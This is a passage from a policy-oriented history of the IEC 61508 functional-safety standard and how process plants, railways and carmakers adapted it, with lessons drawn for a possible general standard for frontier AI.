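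The duty comes from IEC Guide 104, an internal guide for people who write IEC safety standards, and it does not bind ISO. The car industry works mainly through ISO, so carmakers adapted IEC's text by choice. ISO's machinery committee was also free to continue with an older European line of standards.

When IEC circulated a draft of part 4 for a vote in 2025, the cover sheet listed 21 committees with an interest in the text, which gives an idea of how far the status extends. The list includes the committees for railways, machinery, nuclear plants and medical equipment, but not ISO's car committee.

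SC 42 differs in that it belongs to both ISO and IEC, but it would still need a way to get other committees to use a general AI standard. The joint groups it has set up with those committees rely on cooperation, as IEC's dealings with ISO did.

### What the drafters argued about

By 1997 the draft was close to its final form, and Wilson and Black described the arguments behind it. Most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk, and companies' relationships with their regulators could differ greatly from one country to another. Each industry had its own practice. There was also concern that existing plants would have to meet the new standard.

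The drafters usually settled these disputes with careful wording that allowed several ways to meet the same requirement. Sometimes they put the alternatives in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. Wilson and Black warn readers not to assume that all the options are equally good, or that each satisfies the law in every country.

Risk was particularly contentious. Some people wanted the standard to set absolute levels of acceptable risk, while others wanted it to avoid the subject. Some countries doubted that hazard and risk analysis was within the working group's competence. The drafters required companies to identify hazards but did not say how. A company must then work out how much its protection has to reduce the risk. It can calculate this, as in the reactor example, or use a risk graph, a chart that converts a few judgements about the hazard into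 a SIL.

This made agreement possible but left some work to users. One of the risk graphs in the annex came from the machinery sector. Wilson and Black thought process plants might have difficulty with it, and they expected each sector to produce its own. They also pointed out that a SIL read from a graph may meet only the minimum requirements, so a company may still have to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the test in British law. Two companies could therefore follow the same standard and end up with different amounts of protection.

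Ziosi and colleagues criticise AI developers for not tying their thresholds to levels of risk. The functional safety committees never agreed on an acceptable level of risk either, but they did agree on a scale for stating it and on the work a company must do before it claims a place on that scale. An AI committee would probably find it harder to agree on the work than on the scale, because it has so little experience with frontier models.

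The drafters also had some technical disputes, mostly because the data were poor. They wanted to say how many duplicate components a system needs and how often to test them. That is fairly easy with reliable failure rates, but many industries did not have them. Some suppliers also claimed, "without any real evidence", that their equipment detected nearly all its own faults. Designs varied so much that the group could not agree on how well they performed, so it agreed only on the methods engineers should use to work this out.

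The hardest figure to estimate was how often duplicate parts would fail together. Suppose the reactor has two identical controllers, either of which can close the valve, and each has a 1% chance of being out of action when the pressure rises. If they fail independently, the chance that both are out is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But a power surge could disable both of them. Engineers allow for this with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect both units at once:

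| Beta factor | Both fail from a shared cause | Both fail independently | Total | SIL range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | about 0.0001 | about 0.0011 | 2 |
| 2% | 0.0002 | about 0.0001 | about 0.0003 | 3 |

The choice of beta factor can therefore move the controllers from one SIL to another. With the higher figure, a third controller would also add little, because the shared failures would remain. Wilson and Black describe this effect and say that neither the models nor the data were good enough to settle the matter. They recommend a pragmatic approach and good judgement. The group did agree on how engineers should make shared failures less common, so it again had more success with working practices than with numbers.

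Several other disputes were about whether the drafters had any business telling other people what to do:

- Some countries thought that safety management was outside the working group's scope. The group kept the requirements, reworded a number of paragraphs and changed the title to "Management of Functional Safety".
- The draft required companies to set safety functions and SILs for mechanical and other protection as well. Some countries objected that instrument engineers would be telling other engineers how to do their jobs. Wilson and Black remark that this might have been needed, but the group reduced the requirement. Companies would only have to take the other protection into account when they decided what the electronics must do.
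- Readers got the impression that they would have to produce a large number of new documents. The group removed all the document titles and simply required companies to record the information and keep it.
- Many requirements made no sense for simple equipment. The group agreed to say that companies could leave some out if they justified this during safety planning.

The last of these had a long-term effect. IEC's 2004 guide exempts "low complexity" systems, such as a switch that cuts the power to a motor through a relay, from the basic safety publication status. Engineers can work out everything such a system will do when a part fails. BSI's text of the software part for the new edition also contains the exemption.

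None of these compromises seems to have damaged the core of the standard. Wilson and Black considered safety management, the lifecycle and independent assessment "firmly established" by 1997, and all three are still in the standard. But the compromises also show how a general committee can give way on matters at the edge of its scope. It was easier to agree on the electronics than on how the electronics, the relief valve and the operators should work together, although the reactor's safety depends on all of them.

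### Does a text from process plants fit vehicles?

Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist from Bielefeld, Germany, who has worked on revising IEC 61508, thinks its supposedly general approach comes from one kind of industry. In this approach, as described in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies* (Ladkin, 2013), society sets an acceptable rate of dangerous failure. Engineers check whether their design meets it, and if it doesn't, they add safety functions until it does.

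This works well for a pipe that carries hot or corrosive fluid. The engineers can wrap the pipe to contain a burst, or fit pressure sensors and valves that stop the flow. They can usually add this protection without changing what the pipe is for.

Ladkin's counterexample is a vehicle whose driver and control system work against each other. The driver corrects a swerve, the control system responds, the driver corrects again, and each correction makes the swings larger. The same problem occurs in aircraft. To prevent it, engineers need to know which conditions start the swings and how often drivers will encounter those conditions. They usually know neither when they design the vehicle. Ladkin concludes that IEC 61508 does not help engineers find or avoid this behaviour, even though systems of this kind make up a significant share of those the standard is meant to cover.

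The phrase "dangerous failure" causes a related problem. An aircraft that pitches down sharply just before landing may well crash. But designers deliberately let pilots do this, because they may need to avoid another aircraft. The aircraft has done what it was designed to do, so it seems wrong to call the event a failure, however dangerous it is. (Ladkin has separate objections to the use of SILs for software.)

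Brazendale's account of the 1995 draft supports the claim about origins. It calls separating control from protection good practice "particularly in the process industries", and describes a rule based on that separation. Engineers could not claim that the reactor's ordinary control system would cause a demand on the emergency valve less often than once in 10 years unless that control system had gone through the IEC 1508 process. Even if the supplier had evidence for once in 50 years, the engineers would have to assume once in 10, and make the valve system five times as reliable as the evidence suggested it needed to be. This precaution is sensible in a plant but little use for a car's steering, where there may be no second system to make more reliable.

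The introduction to the second edition of IEC 61508 says the drafters chose a unified approach to give all electrically based safety systems "a rational and consistent technical policy", and left the details to sector committees. According to IEC's guide, a control system may itself carry out safety functions, in which case the standard applies to it directly.

Fowler goes further and argues that the principles suit transport very well. The standard's definition of "equipment under control" includes transport and medical equipment. Fowler suggests that the term could even cover the flow of traffic along a road, the movement of trains on a track, or the aircraft passing through a piece of airspace. All of these are dangerous if unmanaged, and signals or air traffic controllers reduce the risk. On this reading, the rail and air traffic industries would have done better to follow the general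 principles more closely.

Ladkin and Fowler may both be right, because they are describing different cases. Railway signals protect trains much as the valve protects the reactor, but in the handling of a single vehicle, the danger comes from the control system's ordinary behaviour. ISO's guideline for carmakers makes a similar point about airbags. Fowler also admits that it can be hard to estimate the risk before any protection is added, especially in transport, although the standard allows ways around this. The objection therefore counts against using the process-plant model everywhere, but doesn't show that a general standard must fail.

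Frontier AI poses both kinds of danger. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is a separate protection, somewhat like the valve, and engineers can measure how often it misses such a request. But if a model gives bad medical advice or gradually misleads its user, the harm comes from the same process that produces its useful answers, and there may be no obvious place to add a separate safeguard. A general AI standard built mainly around added safeguards would probably cover the first kind of danger much better than the second.

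### The third edition

IEC asked for comments on the second edition in 2017. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) reports that it received a little over 250 from the 30 or more national committees in SC 65A, and that more than 20 task groups began working on them. Formally declaring a revision would have started a two-year timetable, so the committees decided to wait until they were fairly sure of having a draft that dealt with all the comments.

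Cybersecurity was one of the difficult subjects, although everyone agreed that the details belonged in other standards. Ladkin proposed requiring companies to analyse security risks during their hazard and risk analysis, set requirements to deal with any weaknesses, meet those requirements and document the work. Others wanted to remove the subject entirely, comparing it with electrical safety, which has its own standards and is not mentioned in IEC 61508. In October 2022, Ladkin's announcement *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* said that security had essentially been left out. The latest description, IEC (2026), puts the outcome somewhere between the two proposals, with binding security requirements only in the hazard and risk analysis.

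IEC's cover sheets show that it circulated part 4 of the draft for vote on 14 February 2025 and closed the vote on 9 May. For part 6, the vote ran from 14 March to 6 June (IEC, 2025). The 61508 Association wrongly dates the draft for vote to early 2026. That date may come from Germany, where the draft of IEC 61508-1 was published in November 2025 and was open for comment until 28 January 2026.

IEC registered the final draft of part 2 for approval on 29 May 2026, according to the Albanian standards body's entry for IEC 61508-2. As of December 2026, the final vote on the first three parts has closed, but IEC has not published them, almost ten years after the call for comments.

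Some of the changes are older than that. In 2013 Ladkin complained that the rules for reusing existing software were inadequate, and the German committee had a proposal ready. IEC published a separate specification for such software in 2016. According to IEC (2026), the new software part brings those requirements into the main standard and extends them to higher integrity levels. A list of recommended methods for frontier models would be out of date long before a committee working at this speed could revise it. However, the lifecycle and the four-level scale in IEC 61508 have needed much less revision since the 1990s.

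The new edition defines AI but sets few requirements specific to it. Part 4 adds "software technology classes" as a term for AI. A note in BSI's text of part 3 refers engineers to a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report and the TS 22440 series for details. Anyone who wants to use a trained model in the reactor's controller will therefore depend largely on TS 22440, which SC 42 and SC 65A are writing together.

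## Process plants and railways: sector standards close to the parent

IEC intended each industry to derive its own standard from IEC 61508. The process and railway industries came closest to doing so. The subcommittee that wrote IEC 61508 also wrote the process standard, and had instructions to make the two agree. The railway committees combined early drafts of IEC 61508 with existing railway rules.

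### Two lines of descent for the process standard

SC 65A started on IEC 61511 before it had finished IEC 61508. The terms of reference, which Brazendale reproduced in 1995, required the new standard to conform to the three main parts of IEC 61508 and the drafters to take account of documents that process companies were using or writing. Brazendale singles out two of these documents: a draft American standard, S84.01, from the engineering society ISA, and a guideline from NAMUR, a German association of process companies. Thirteen countries agreed to take part, including the United States, Germany, Britain, Japan and China.

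ISA published S84.01 in 1996, before IEC had published any part of the parent standard, IEC 61508, and people still disagree about who learned from whom. ISA describes its standard as the basis for the first edition of IEC 61511. *Functional safety* (Generowicz, 2016), an Australian account, similarly describes IEC as adopting a standard that Americans had developed. In a post for ISA, van Beurden and Goble credit the society's SP84 committee with methods that later spread to machinery, lifts, cars and many other sectors. The certification company exida thinks that the ISA committee and Germany's VDE 0801 both contributed a great deal to IEC 61508 itself. By contrast, IEC's *Functional safety* (2003), the first part of IEC 61511, places that standard within the framework of IEC 61508.

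ISA published its standard before IEC 61508 came out (Gruhn (2015), in *Reader Feedback*), but the drafting dates don't show that ISA started first. *Safety of High Speed Ground Transportation Systems* (Luedeke, 1995), a survey for the US Department of Transportation, describes two IEC drafts, one for software and one for complete systems, from the working groups that went on to write IEC 61508. BSI's versions have reference numbers starting with 89, which probably stands for 1989, and the British railway industry was already adapting the software draft in 1991. Paul Gruhn had been a member of the ISA committee for 25 years when he wrote to the magazine *Control* in January 2015, so the committee was at work by about 1990.

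The IEC and ISA committees worked at the same time, and by 1995 their drafts were much alike. IEC 61511 most likely took its framework from IEC 61508 and much of its process-industry content from S84.01, which already resembled IEC 61508. The railways were using IEC's drafts years before ISA published anything, which is hard to reconcile with the larger claim that other sectors got their methods from ISA.

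The same people also worked on both texts. According to Control's *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards*, leaders of the ISA committee had key roles in writing IEC 61511. Angela Summers, for example, joined the ISA committee in the 1990s and the IEC one later that decade. The people she names in an ISA profile as her teachers at those early meetings came from Shell, DuPont, Celanese and ExxonMobil. A DuPont engineer still chaired the ISA committee when ISA (2004) published the second edition of its standard. These companies run dangerous plants and buy safety equipment, so buyers in the process industry strongly influenced the standard.

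### What IEC 61511 kept and what it left to the parent

The safety lifecycle and safety integrity levels, which IEC calls fundamental to IEC 61511, both come from the parent standard. Like the parent, IEC 61511 leaves each company to work out the safety integrity level for its own safety functions.

Some of the vocabulary changed to suit plant engineers. They call the reactor's sensor, controller and valve a safety instrumented system. Closing the valve when the pressure gets too high is a safety instrumented function.

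The main change was in who the standard is for. IEC wrote IEC 61511 for companies that design, assemble and use safety systems in process plants, and sent the manufacturers of devices back to IEC 61508. For the reactor, the work divides like this:

| Task | Standard to follow |
|---|---|
| Developing a new pressure sensor for safety use | IEC 61508 |
| Writing the software built into the controller | IEC 61508, part 3 |
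| Programming the shutdown logic in a general-purpose language | IEC 61508, part 3 |
| Programming the shutdown logic in a restricted language meant for such controllers | IEC 61511 |
| Using a sensor that its maker developed under IEC 61508 | IEC 61511 |
| Using a sensor that has proved itself in service | IEC 61511 |

This is roughly the saving that supporters of a parent standard promise. The restricted languages limit what an engineer can get wrong, so IEC could ask less of engineers who use them than of those writing software from scratch. This division also means that IEC 61511 can't stand alone, because a process company that buys new devices depends on the parent standard, which its own engineers may never read.

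The process standard, IEC 61511, continued to draw on IEC 61508 after it was first published. In 2010, the second edition of IEC 61508 introduced a new way to decide how many duplicate components a function needs. It also introduced "systematic capability", a measure of how well a component's developers have guarded against mistakes. Generowicz reports that IEC 61511 adopted both ideas six years later, in its 2016 edition.

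### A rule that plants did not follow

Many plants had not complied with the old method for duplicate components, so the new one was welcome. Valves in safety systems tend to fail by sticking open, which is dangerous, so engineers often put several in a row. Suppose each valve fails to close 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, two valves would both fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases, which is good enough for SIL 3.

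The first edition of IEC 61511 nevertheless required three valves for SIL 3, unless the plant could test them continuously and automatically, which is seldom practical. The drafters knew that failure data were poor and wanted a margin for error. But plants often had no room for a third valve, and adding one raised costs and the chance that a valve would close for no reason and stop production. Generowicz says that most plants fitted two and that "non-compliance is widespread".

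Since the 2016 edition, two valves have been enough, provided the company has credible, documented reliability data from similar equipment in similar conditions. Accepting data in place of more valves was sensible if companies actually collect it, but otherwise the new edition has mostly allowed what they were already doing.

Generowicz, an engineering manager who works with these systems, thinks the process sector also largely ignored the standard's management requirements, which cover companies' own organisations, and blames plant owners in particular. The 2016 edition has firmer rules in response. Companies must have a formal procedure for managing competence, log every bypass of a safety device, and get an independent assessment before they modify a system. Generowicz gives no figures for compliance, but the criticism is notable because it comes from a supporter of the standard who considers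 it practicable.

### Existing plants and the regulators

When ISA adopted IEC 61511 in 2004, it added one sentence, a "grandfather clause" taken from the US process safety rule. That rule lets a company keep equipment built to older practices if it determines and documents that the equipment is designed, maintained, tested and operated safely. According to Gruhn, the clause was the only difference between the American and international texts.

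Gruhn was replying to an article by Béla Lipták, who had called the American standard a relaxed version of the IEC ones and said it did not apply to plants from before 1996. Gruhn answered that it does apply to them, which is why the clause was necessary. He is right that the clause is not a complete exemption, since the owner still has to show that the old system is safe. But the owner makes that judgement, and can make it without rebuilding the system to the current standard. The clause is therefore a compromise over existing plants, which had worried the drafters of IEC 61508. In the latest American edition, ISA has adopted IEC's text without changes. Roche and Summers describe this as complete alignment in *Evolutionary Themes from ISA 84 to ISA 61511*.

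The process safety rule also made a voluntary standard hard to avoid in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued the rule in 1992. It requires companies with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA chose not to write all the industry's codes and standards into the rule, so companies needed another way to know which practices would count.

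S84.01 gave process plants a standard for safety instrumented systems. When ISA asked about its status, OSHA (2000) replied that it was a recognised good practice, though not the only acceptable one. A company that documented its decision to follow S84.01, and then met it along with OSHA's other requirements for these systems, would be in compliance. OSHA also warned companies outside the process safety rule that they could be breaking the law if their safety systems did not conform to S84.01 and the resulting hazards could seriously harm workers. The warning was based on the general duty clause, which makes every employer responsible for dealing with serious hazards.

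OSHA later gave the 2004 edition the same recognition, as *Control* reported, so an international text became an accepted way to satisfy an American regulator. OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016) sets out how inspectors should apply the good-practice requirements in general. OSHA's recognition had a gap, because S84.01 does not define when a plant needs a safety instrumented system, and OSHA left that decision to the employer.

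Other countries reached a similar position in different ways. In Britain, HSE treats IEC 61511 as good practice for process plants. Australian legislation does not refer to IEC 61511 directly, although some codes of practice do. Generowicz traces the obligation to follow the standard to the general duty of care. A company that ignored a well-established standard could be accused of negligence after an accident, and regulators now expect a reasonable level of compliance.

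### Railways worked from IEC's drafts

European railways began studying electronic signalling well before the IEC started work on functional safety. In 1969, the research office of the International Union of Railways (UIC) set up two committees on the subject. They produced about 30 reports, and UIC summarised the results in a 1990 recommendation on how to specify, design and validate safety systems. The recommendation let each railway decide the level of safety it required. Countries also had their own rules. The most important were probably Mü 8004, the German Federal Railway's requirements for approving signalling equipment.

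The European Community wanted common standards, so two working groups at CENELEC drafted them. WGA1 wrote the software standard, which became EN 50128, and WGA2 wrote the one for signalling electronics, which became EN 50129. Luedeke spoke to the organisations involved when the texts were in their fifth or sixth draft. He reports that they drew mainly on Mü 8004 and on the two IEC drafts, covering software and complete systems, that later developed into IEC 61508.

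This settles a good part of the question of ancestry. The railway standards do descend from the work on IEC 61508, but from its drafts and not from the published standard. The connection is also stronger for some of them than for others:

- **EN 50128 (software)** is the closest relative. Officials at the German Federal Railway's approval office in Munich said the text would be very similar to IEC's software draft. Luedeke had not seen the railway draft and relied on what they said.
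- **EN 50129 (signalling electronics)** seems more mixed. Luedeke did read a draft of it, and the structure follows the railway custom of a formal proof of safety, with safety integrity levels included. IRSE News (2014), a magazine for signalling engineers, lists an earlier version from 1998, the year in which IEC published the first parts of IEC 61508.
- **EN 50126 (the whole railway system)** is the least certain. Luedeke mentions a separate CENELEC draft on specifying and demonstrating safety, whose title suggests an early version of EN 50126, but does not identify its sources.

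Later descriptions usually simplify this. Like CLEARSY, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *CENELEC standard EN 50128:2011* calls all three an adaptation of IEC 61508. But it also says the drafters took account of successful French systems, including SACEM, which controls trains on one of the busiest lines in Paris. SACEM's developers had used mathematical proof to check its software. "Adaptation" is a fair description of the content, since anyone who knows IEC 61508 will recognise the lifecycle and the levels, but railway engineers also contributed a lot of their own experience.

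The IEC drafts spread quickly in Britain. In 1991, the Railway Industry Association, with the British Railways Board and London Underground, issued a specification mainly to explain how signalling engineers should use IEC's software draft. It listed 30 techniques for verifying and testing software, each rated as mandatory, highly recommended, useful, not recommended or forbidden at each safety integrity level. British Rail's research department treated this document as its standard, seven years before IEC published the parent standard.

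The railway standard EN 50128 also differs from its parent. It has a level 0 below the usual four, for software whose failure would not be expected to cost lives. The 2001 text of *Railway applications* covers everything from signalling to management information systems, so it needed a category for the less critical software. It is also not retrospective, so an existing system has to meet the whole standard only after major modifications. Like the American process engineers, the railways made sure that a new standard would not force them to replace all their existing systems.

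### Who approved what

Luedeke's survey shows who had a stake in the CENELEC standards, but it does not list the members of the working groups, so we can't tell which companies wrote which clauses. The suppliers it covers include Siemens, ABB Signal of Sweden, Matra of France and Sasib of Italy. The customers include British Rail, the German Federal Railway, the French national railway SNCF and Swedish State Railways. Two other bodies linked the drafting to European policy: a joint committee that set priorities for railway standards, and the Community of European Railways, which was the go-between for UIC and the European Community.

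Every country in the survey for which Luedeke describes the process already had some way of approving a new system:

| Country and system | Who examined the safety evidence | Who gave final approval |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, equipment bought by British Rail | A group of British Rail experts, perhaps with an outside organisation | The part of British Rail that would use it |
| Germany, national railway | The German Federal Railway's central office | The same office |
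| Germany, other transport systems | An independent assessor such as TÜV Rheinland | The local government authority |
| France, urban transport | A committee of the client, a government agency and sometimes outside experts | The same committee |
| Sweden | A third party and the national railway authority | The national railway authority |

In Britain, the Railway Inspectorate, then part of HSE, also audited the evidence. Sweden had no national standard for the design of such systems, and ABB Signal used its own rules. Approval was therefore possible without a common standard, but a supplier that wanted to sell the same equipment in several countries had to satisfy different people with different documents in each one. Markus Schneider of Siemens Switzerland, quoted in IRSE News, recalls a long effort to combine these largely national rules into the CENELEC standards.

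### The safety case and the independent assessor

A safety case for railway signalling is an older and more standardised relative of the assurance cases that Bloomfield and Rushby propose for AI. Take an interlocking, the equipment at a junction that stops signallers from setting two routes that would bring trains into conflict. In the draft of EN 50129 that Luedeke describes, the supplier has to provide three kinds of evidence:

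1. **Quality management.** The supplier shows that it controls its work properly throughout the life of the system, normally with an ISO 9001 certificate.
2. **Safety management.** It produces a safety plan, a log of hazards, a risk assessment with safety integrity levels, and plans for checking each stage of the work.
3. **Technical safety.** It shows that the interlocking works correctly when nothing is wrong. It then shows what happens when a component fails, how the system detects this, and how it reaches a safe state, for example by turning the signals red. The evidence also has to cover combinations of faults, and outside influences such as heat and electrical interference.

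The supplier must also list the conditions under which the evidence holds, such as precautions during installation. An independent assessor then examines the case and may carry out further checks. The railway authority makes the final decision, using the safety case and the assessor's findings.

The assessor's job could be demanding. For an early version of the Transrapid magnetic train, TÜV Rheinland worked backwards from the finished machine code to reconstruct what the program was supposed to do, then compared the result with the original specification. By the time of the survey, TÜV no longer did this in full for more complex systems and relied more on tests. It usually agreed with the developer at the start what evidence it would need, which reduced the risk of an argument when the system was almost finished.

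CENELEC's 2024 draft of the 2026 edition still requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It distinguishes generic safety cases, which cover a product or a class of applications, from specific ones, which cover a single installation. The supplier can prove the interlocking's general properties once and then write a smaller case for each junction that meets the conditions in the generic case. This division may be the most useful detail for frontier AI, although Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety apart from its use. A generic case with explicit conditions would not remove that problem, but it would at least make clear what the model's developer has shown and what the company building a product with the model still has to show.

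The 2026 edition does not define how safety authorities should approve a system. This probably made European agreement easier, since each country could keep its own approval process while asking for the same evidence. European law later added another reason to use the standard, because CENELEC's *EN 50129:2018* (2018) is listed as a harmonised standard under the EU directive on the interoperability of railways.

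### One software standard for signals and trains

For some years CENELEC had separate software standards for signalling (EN 50128) and for equipment on board trains (EN 50657). In November 2023 it replaced both with one common standard, EN 50716, whose German title translates as "cross-sector software standard for railways".

*Railway applications* lists familiar contents for EN 50716: software integrity levels, binding criteria for choosing techniques, rules on which roles must be independent of one another, and a clause on software assessment. The guidance now covers iterative software development, in which a team repeats the stages, as well as the older models in which each stage follows the last. An annex relates the standard to the 2016 directive on railway interoperability.

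The Slovak edition of *Railway applications* gives 30 October 2026 as the withdrawal date for the two older standards, almost three years after their replacement came out. CENELEC is already preparing an amendment. The 2026 draft of *Railway applications* would clarify the provisions on AI without changing the technical requirements.

### Why did these transfers take hold?

At least four conditions could explain why process plants and railways accepted so much of the IEC approach. Most were present in both industries, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

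| Condition | Process plants | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| Technology like the parent's | Yes: separate shutdown systems | Mostly: signalling keeps trains apart, and stopping them is usually safe |
| Shared committee members | Yes: SC 65A wrote both standards | Unclear, though the committees shared drafts |
| Existing regulator or approval process | Yes: a general duty to follow good practice | Yes: approval before a system enters service |
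| Few large customers | Partly: some very large operators, but many plants | Yes: mainly national railways |

**Similar technology** must have helped the sector standards stay close to the parent. Both industries were replacing relays with computers at about the same time, and both could usually make a situation safe by stopping something. But similarity did not guarantee a good fit, since the rule about three valves failed in the industry that IEC's drafters knew best. On-board railway software is partial evidence that the approach could also work where the fit was less natural. Brakes and doors are part of how a train ordinarily works and less like a separate shutdown system, yet CENELEC put their software under the same standard as signalling. It did so only after railway engineers had spent more than 20 years adapting the approach, so this shows that the later railway version was flexible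 but is weaker evidence about IEC's original.

The evidence counts most clearly against **shared committee members** as a necessary condition. They helped with the process-plant standard, because the same subcommittee could keep it consistent with the parent. The railway standards came from a different organisation, and access to the parent's drafts seems to have been enough. The railway and parent committees may still have shared some members, and there were certainly institutional links. HSE provided one of the parent's working group chairs and also contained the Railway Inspectorate, while different TÜV organisations worked on industrial controllers and railway systems. A membership list for the CENELEC groups would help to settle whether any members overlapped.

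**A regulator or approval process** came before the standard in both industries. Railway authorities were judging proofs of safety before CENELEC specified what suppliers should put in them, and OSHA's rule on good practice came four years before S84.01. The authorities were already asking for evidence, and the standards made it easier for companies to provide. It does not seem to have mattered much whether the authority approved every system in advance, as on the railways, or could act against a company that fell short of good practice, as in American process plants. We cannot tell from either industry what would have happened without a regulator.

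The influence of **large customers** is the hardest to separate from that of regulators, because on the railways they were often the same organisation. The German Federal Railway was the main customer for Siemens's signalling, and it also examined the safety evidence and approved the equipment. Siemens could have complied to win the contract or to get the approval. The evidence from process plants is more suggestive. Large operators could ask suppliers for evidence, and Gruhn says that certification agencies check the manufacturers' failure figures. Nobody buys safety management from the plant owners themselves, and Generowicz says they neglected it. That fits the idea that powerful customers drive compliance, but the neglect could also be because management requirements are vaguer than failure rates and harder for a regulator to check.

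The market for frontier AI is almost the opposite of the market for railway signalling. A few developers supply a very large number of customers, most of whom lack the bargaining power to demand a safety case. Governments and the biggest corporate buyers might be able to, especially if they agreed on what to ask for.

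## Cars: an industry that took over the drafting

Carmakers were themselves large customers, buying most of their electronics from suppliers. None of them had a customer like the German Federal Railway, which could refuse to buy or approve a system without the right evidence. A working group made up mostly of carmakers and parts companies adapted IEC 61508 into the industry's own standard, ISO 26262. The industry adopted it widely, although no law required it. It is less clear whether the industry also gave itself an easier standard.

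### From a German standard to an ISO committee

Ross dates the German car industry's interest to 2001, when IEC 61508 became a German standard, DIN EN 61508. The VDA, the industry's association, then exchanged official letters with the TÜVs, the technical inspection organisations. These probably concerned what the new standard meant for cars, because the TÜVs were already certifying industrial controllers. The letters led to AK 16, a working group for vehicle manufacturers and equipment suppliers within FAKRA, the industry's German standards committee.

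Ross had spent several years selling and managing safety controllers for industrial plants before moving to the parts supplier Continental Teves and joining AK 16 in 2004, so at least one member knew the parent standard from practice. That year the German side sketched the structure of a car standard and contacted committees in other countries. It worked out concrete parameters with the French in particular.

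People called the draft the "FAKRA-Norm" until it moved to ISO's committee for road vehicles, TC 22. The new ISO group, Working Group 16, first met in Berlin from 31 October to 2 November 2005. (Ross's foreword misprints the year as 2015.) France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and others came from Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain. The later steps appear in a General Motors presentation by D’Ambrosio, in *Automotive Software Safety*:

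- **January 2007:** ISO officially launched the project after a vote of 8 to 1.
- **January 2008:** The working group's members voted 6 to 3 to promote the text to a committee draft.
- **June 2008:** The committee draft passed its ballot.
- **December 2009:** National bodies voted on the draft international standard.
- **April 2011:** They voted on the final draft.

ISO published the standard in November 2011, about six years after the Berlin meeting. IEC had taken about 13 years to produce the first parts of IEC 61508. The carmakers had the advantage of starting from a finished parent standard, but the comparison is still some evidence that an industry can write its own standard fairly quickly.

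D'Ambrosio also lists the working group's members in November 2010, including the carmakers BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat, Toyota, Honda and General Motors, and suppliers such as Bosch, Continental, Valeo and Denso. IBM and MIRA, a British vehicle engineering company, are among the few members that neither make cars nor supply parts for them. An independent consultant chaired the group, and the VDA provided its secretary, Egbert Fritzsche. He is still the German contact for ISO's current revision.

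The list includes no regulator, university or inspection body. It may be incomplete, since two engineers at the inspection company TÜV SÜD call their employer one of the initiators in *Development of an Automotive Standard with focus on Functional Safety (ISO 26262)* (Rau and Weiß, 2008). Outsiders could also comment through their national committees, but some of those committees belonged to the industry too. A 2005 presentation on TC 22, published by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, shows that FAKRA settled the German position and SAE, the automotive engineering society, settled the American one.

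The industry also had a defensive reason to write its own standard. In 2009 it looked as if ISO 26262 might leave out trucks and motorcycles. *Application of ISO 26262 in Distributed Development ISO 26262 in Reality* warned that IEC 61508 would then apply to those vehicles, and companies would have to work to both standards at once. It proposed treating ISO 26262 as the adaptation of IEC 61508 for every kind of road vehicle. The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, but the second, in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

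### Why the parent standard did not fit

IEC 61508 was awkward for cars because of mass production, safety functions built into the ordinary controls, drivers who can intervene, and split development. An electronic throttle shows how these problems arise. *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a chapter of a 2012 National Academies report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a system in which two sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal, and a processor uses their signals to open the throttle. If the signals disagree, the processor records a fault. A second "watchdog" processor looks for faults that the main one misses. Depending on the fault, the system may limit the engine's power so that the driver can get home slowly, or stop the engine.

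The reactor's valve was a separate safeguard, but in a car the checks are inside the system that makes it move. Stopping isn't always safe, because a car that loses power can strand its driver in a dangerous place. A design mistake will also be in every car of that model.

Suppliers design most of these parts and keep their designs confidential because they compete with one another. The carmaker may therefore know little about what is inside a component its car's safety depends on. ISO 26262 sets requirements for relations with suppliers and has a procedure for parts that a supplier develops before it knows which car they will go into. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A chipmaker, for example, writes down what it assumes a car will require of its processor and designs the processor to meet those assumptions. The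 carmaker later checks whether the assumptions hold for its own vehicle.

Developers of general-purpose AI models could state their assumptions in the same way, much as railway suppliers do in generic safety cases. But a model's functions are much harder to specify than a processor's.

### Levels A to D

ISO 26262 replaces the four SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers grade each hazardous event on three scales:

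- **Severity** runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to kill.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. As a guide, E4 means more than 10% of driving time.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3. At C2, at least 90% of drivers or other people involved could normally avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% could.

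A table then gives the level. For the highest severity, S3, it reads as follows, where QM means that ordinary quality management is enough:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Suppose a car's power steering could turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed. A resulting crash could kill people (S3), the car spends a lot of its time at such speeds (E4), and the motor is too strong for most drivers to resist (C3), so the result is level D. With a weaker motor that nine drivers in ten could overpower, severity and exposure are the same, but controllability is C2, so the result is level C.

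If none of the grades is zero, engineers can get the table's result by adding the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The two steering systems score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

The level determines how much work follows. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011) lists methods in tables and rates each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the level. A company can use other methods if it explains why they meet the requirement. It can also depart from a requirement if it has a rationale and someone assesses it under the standard's rules.

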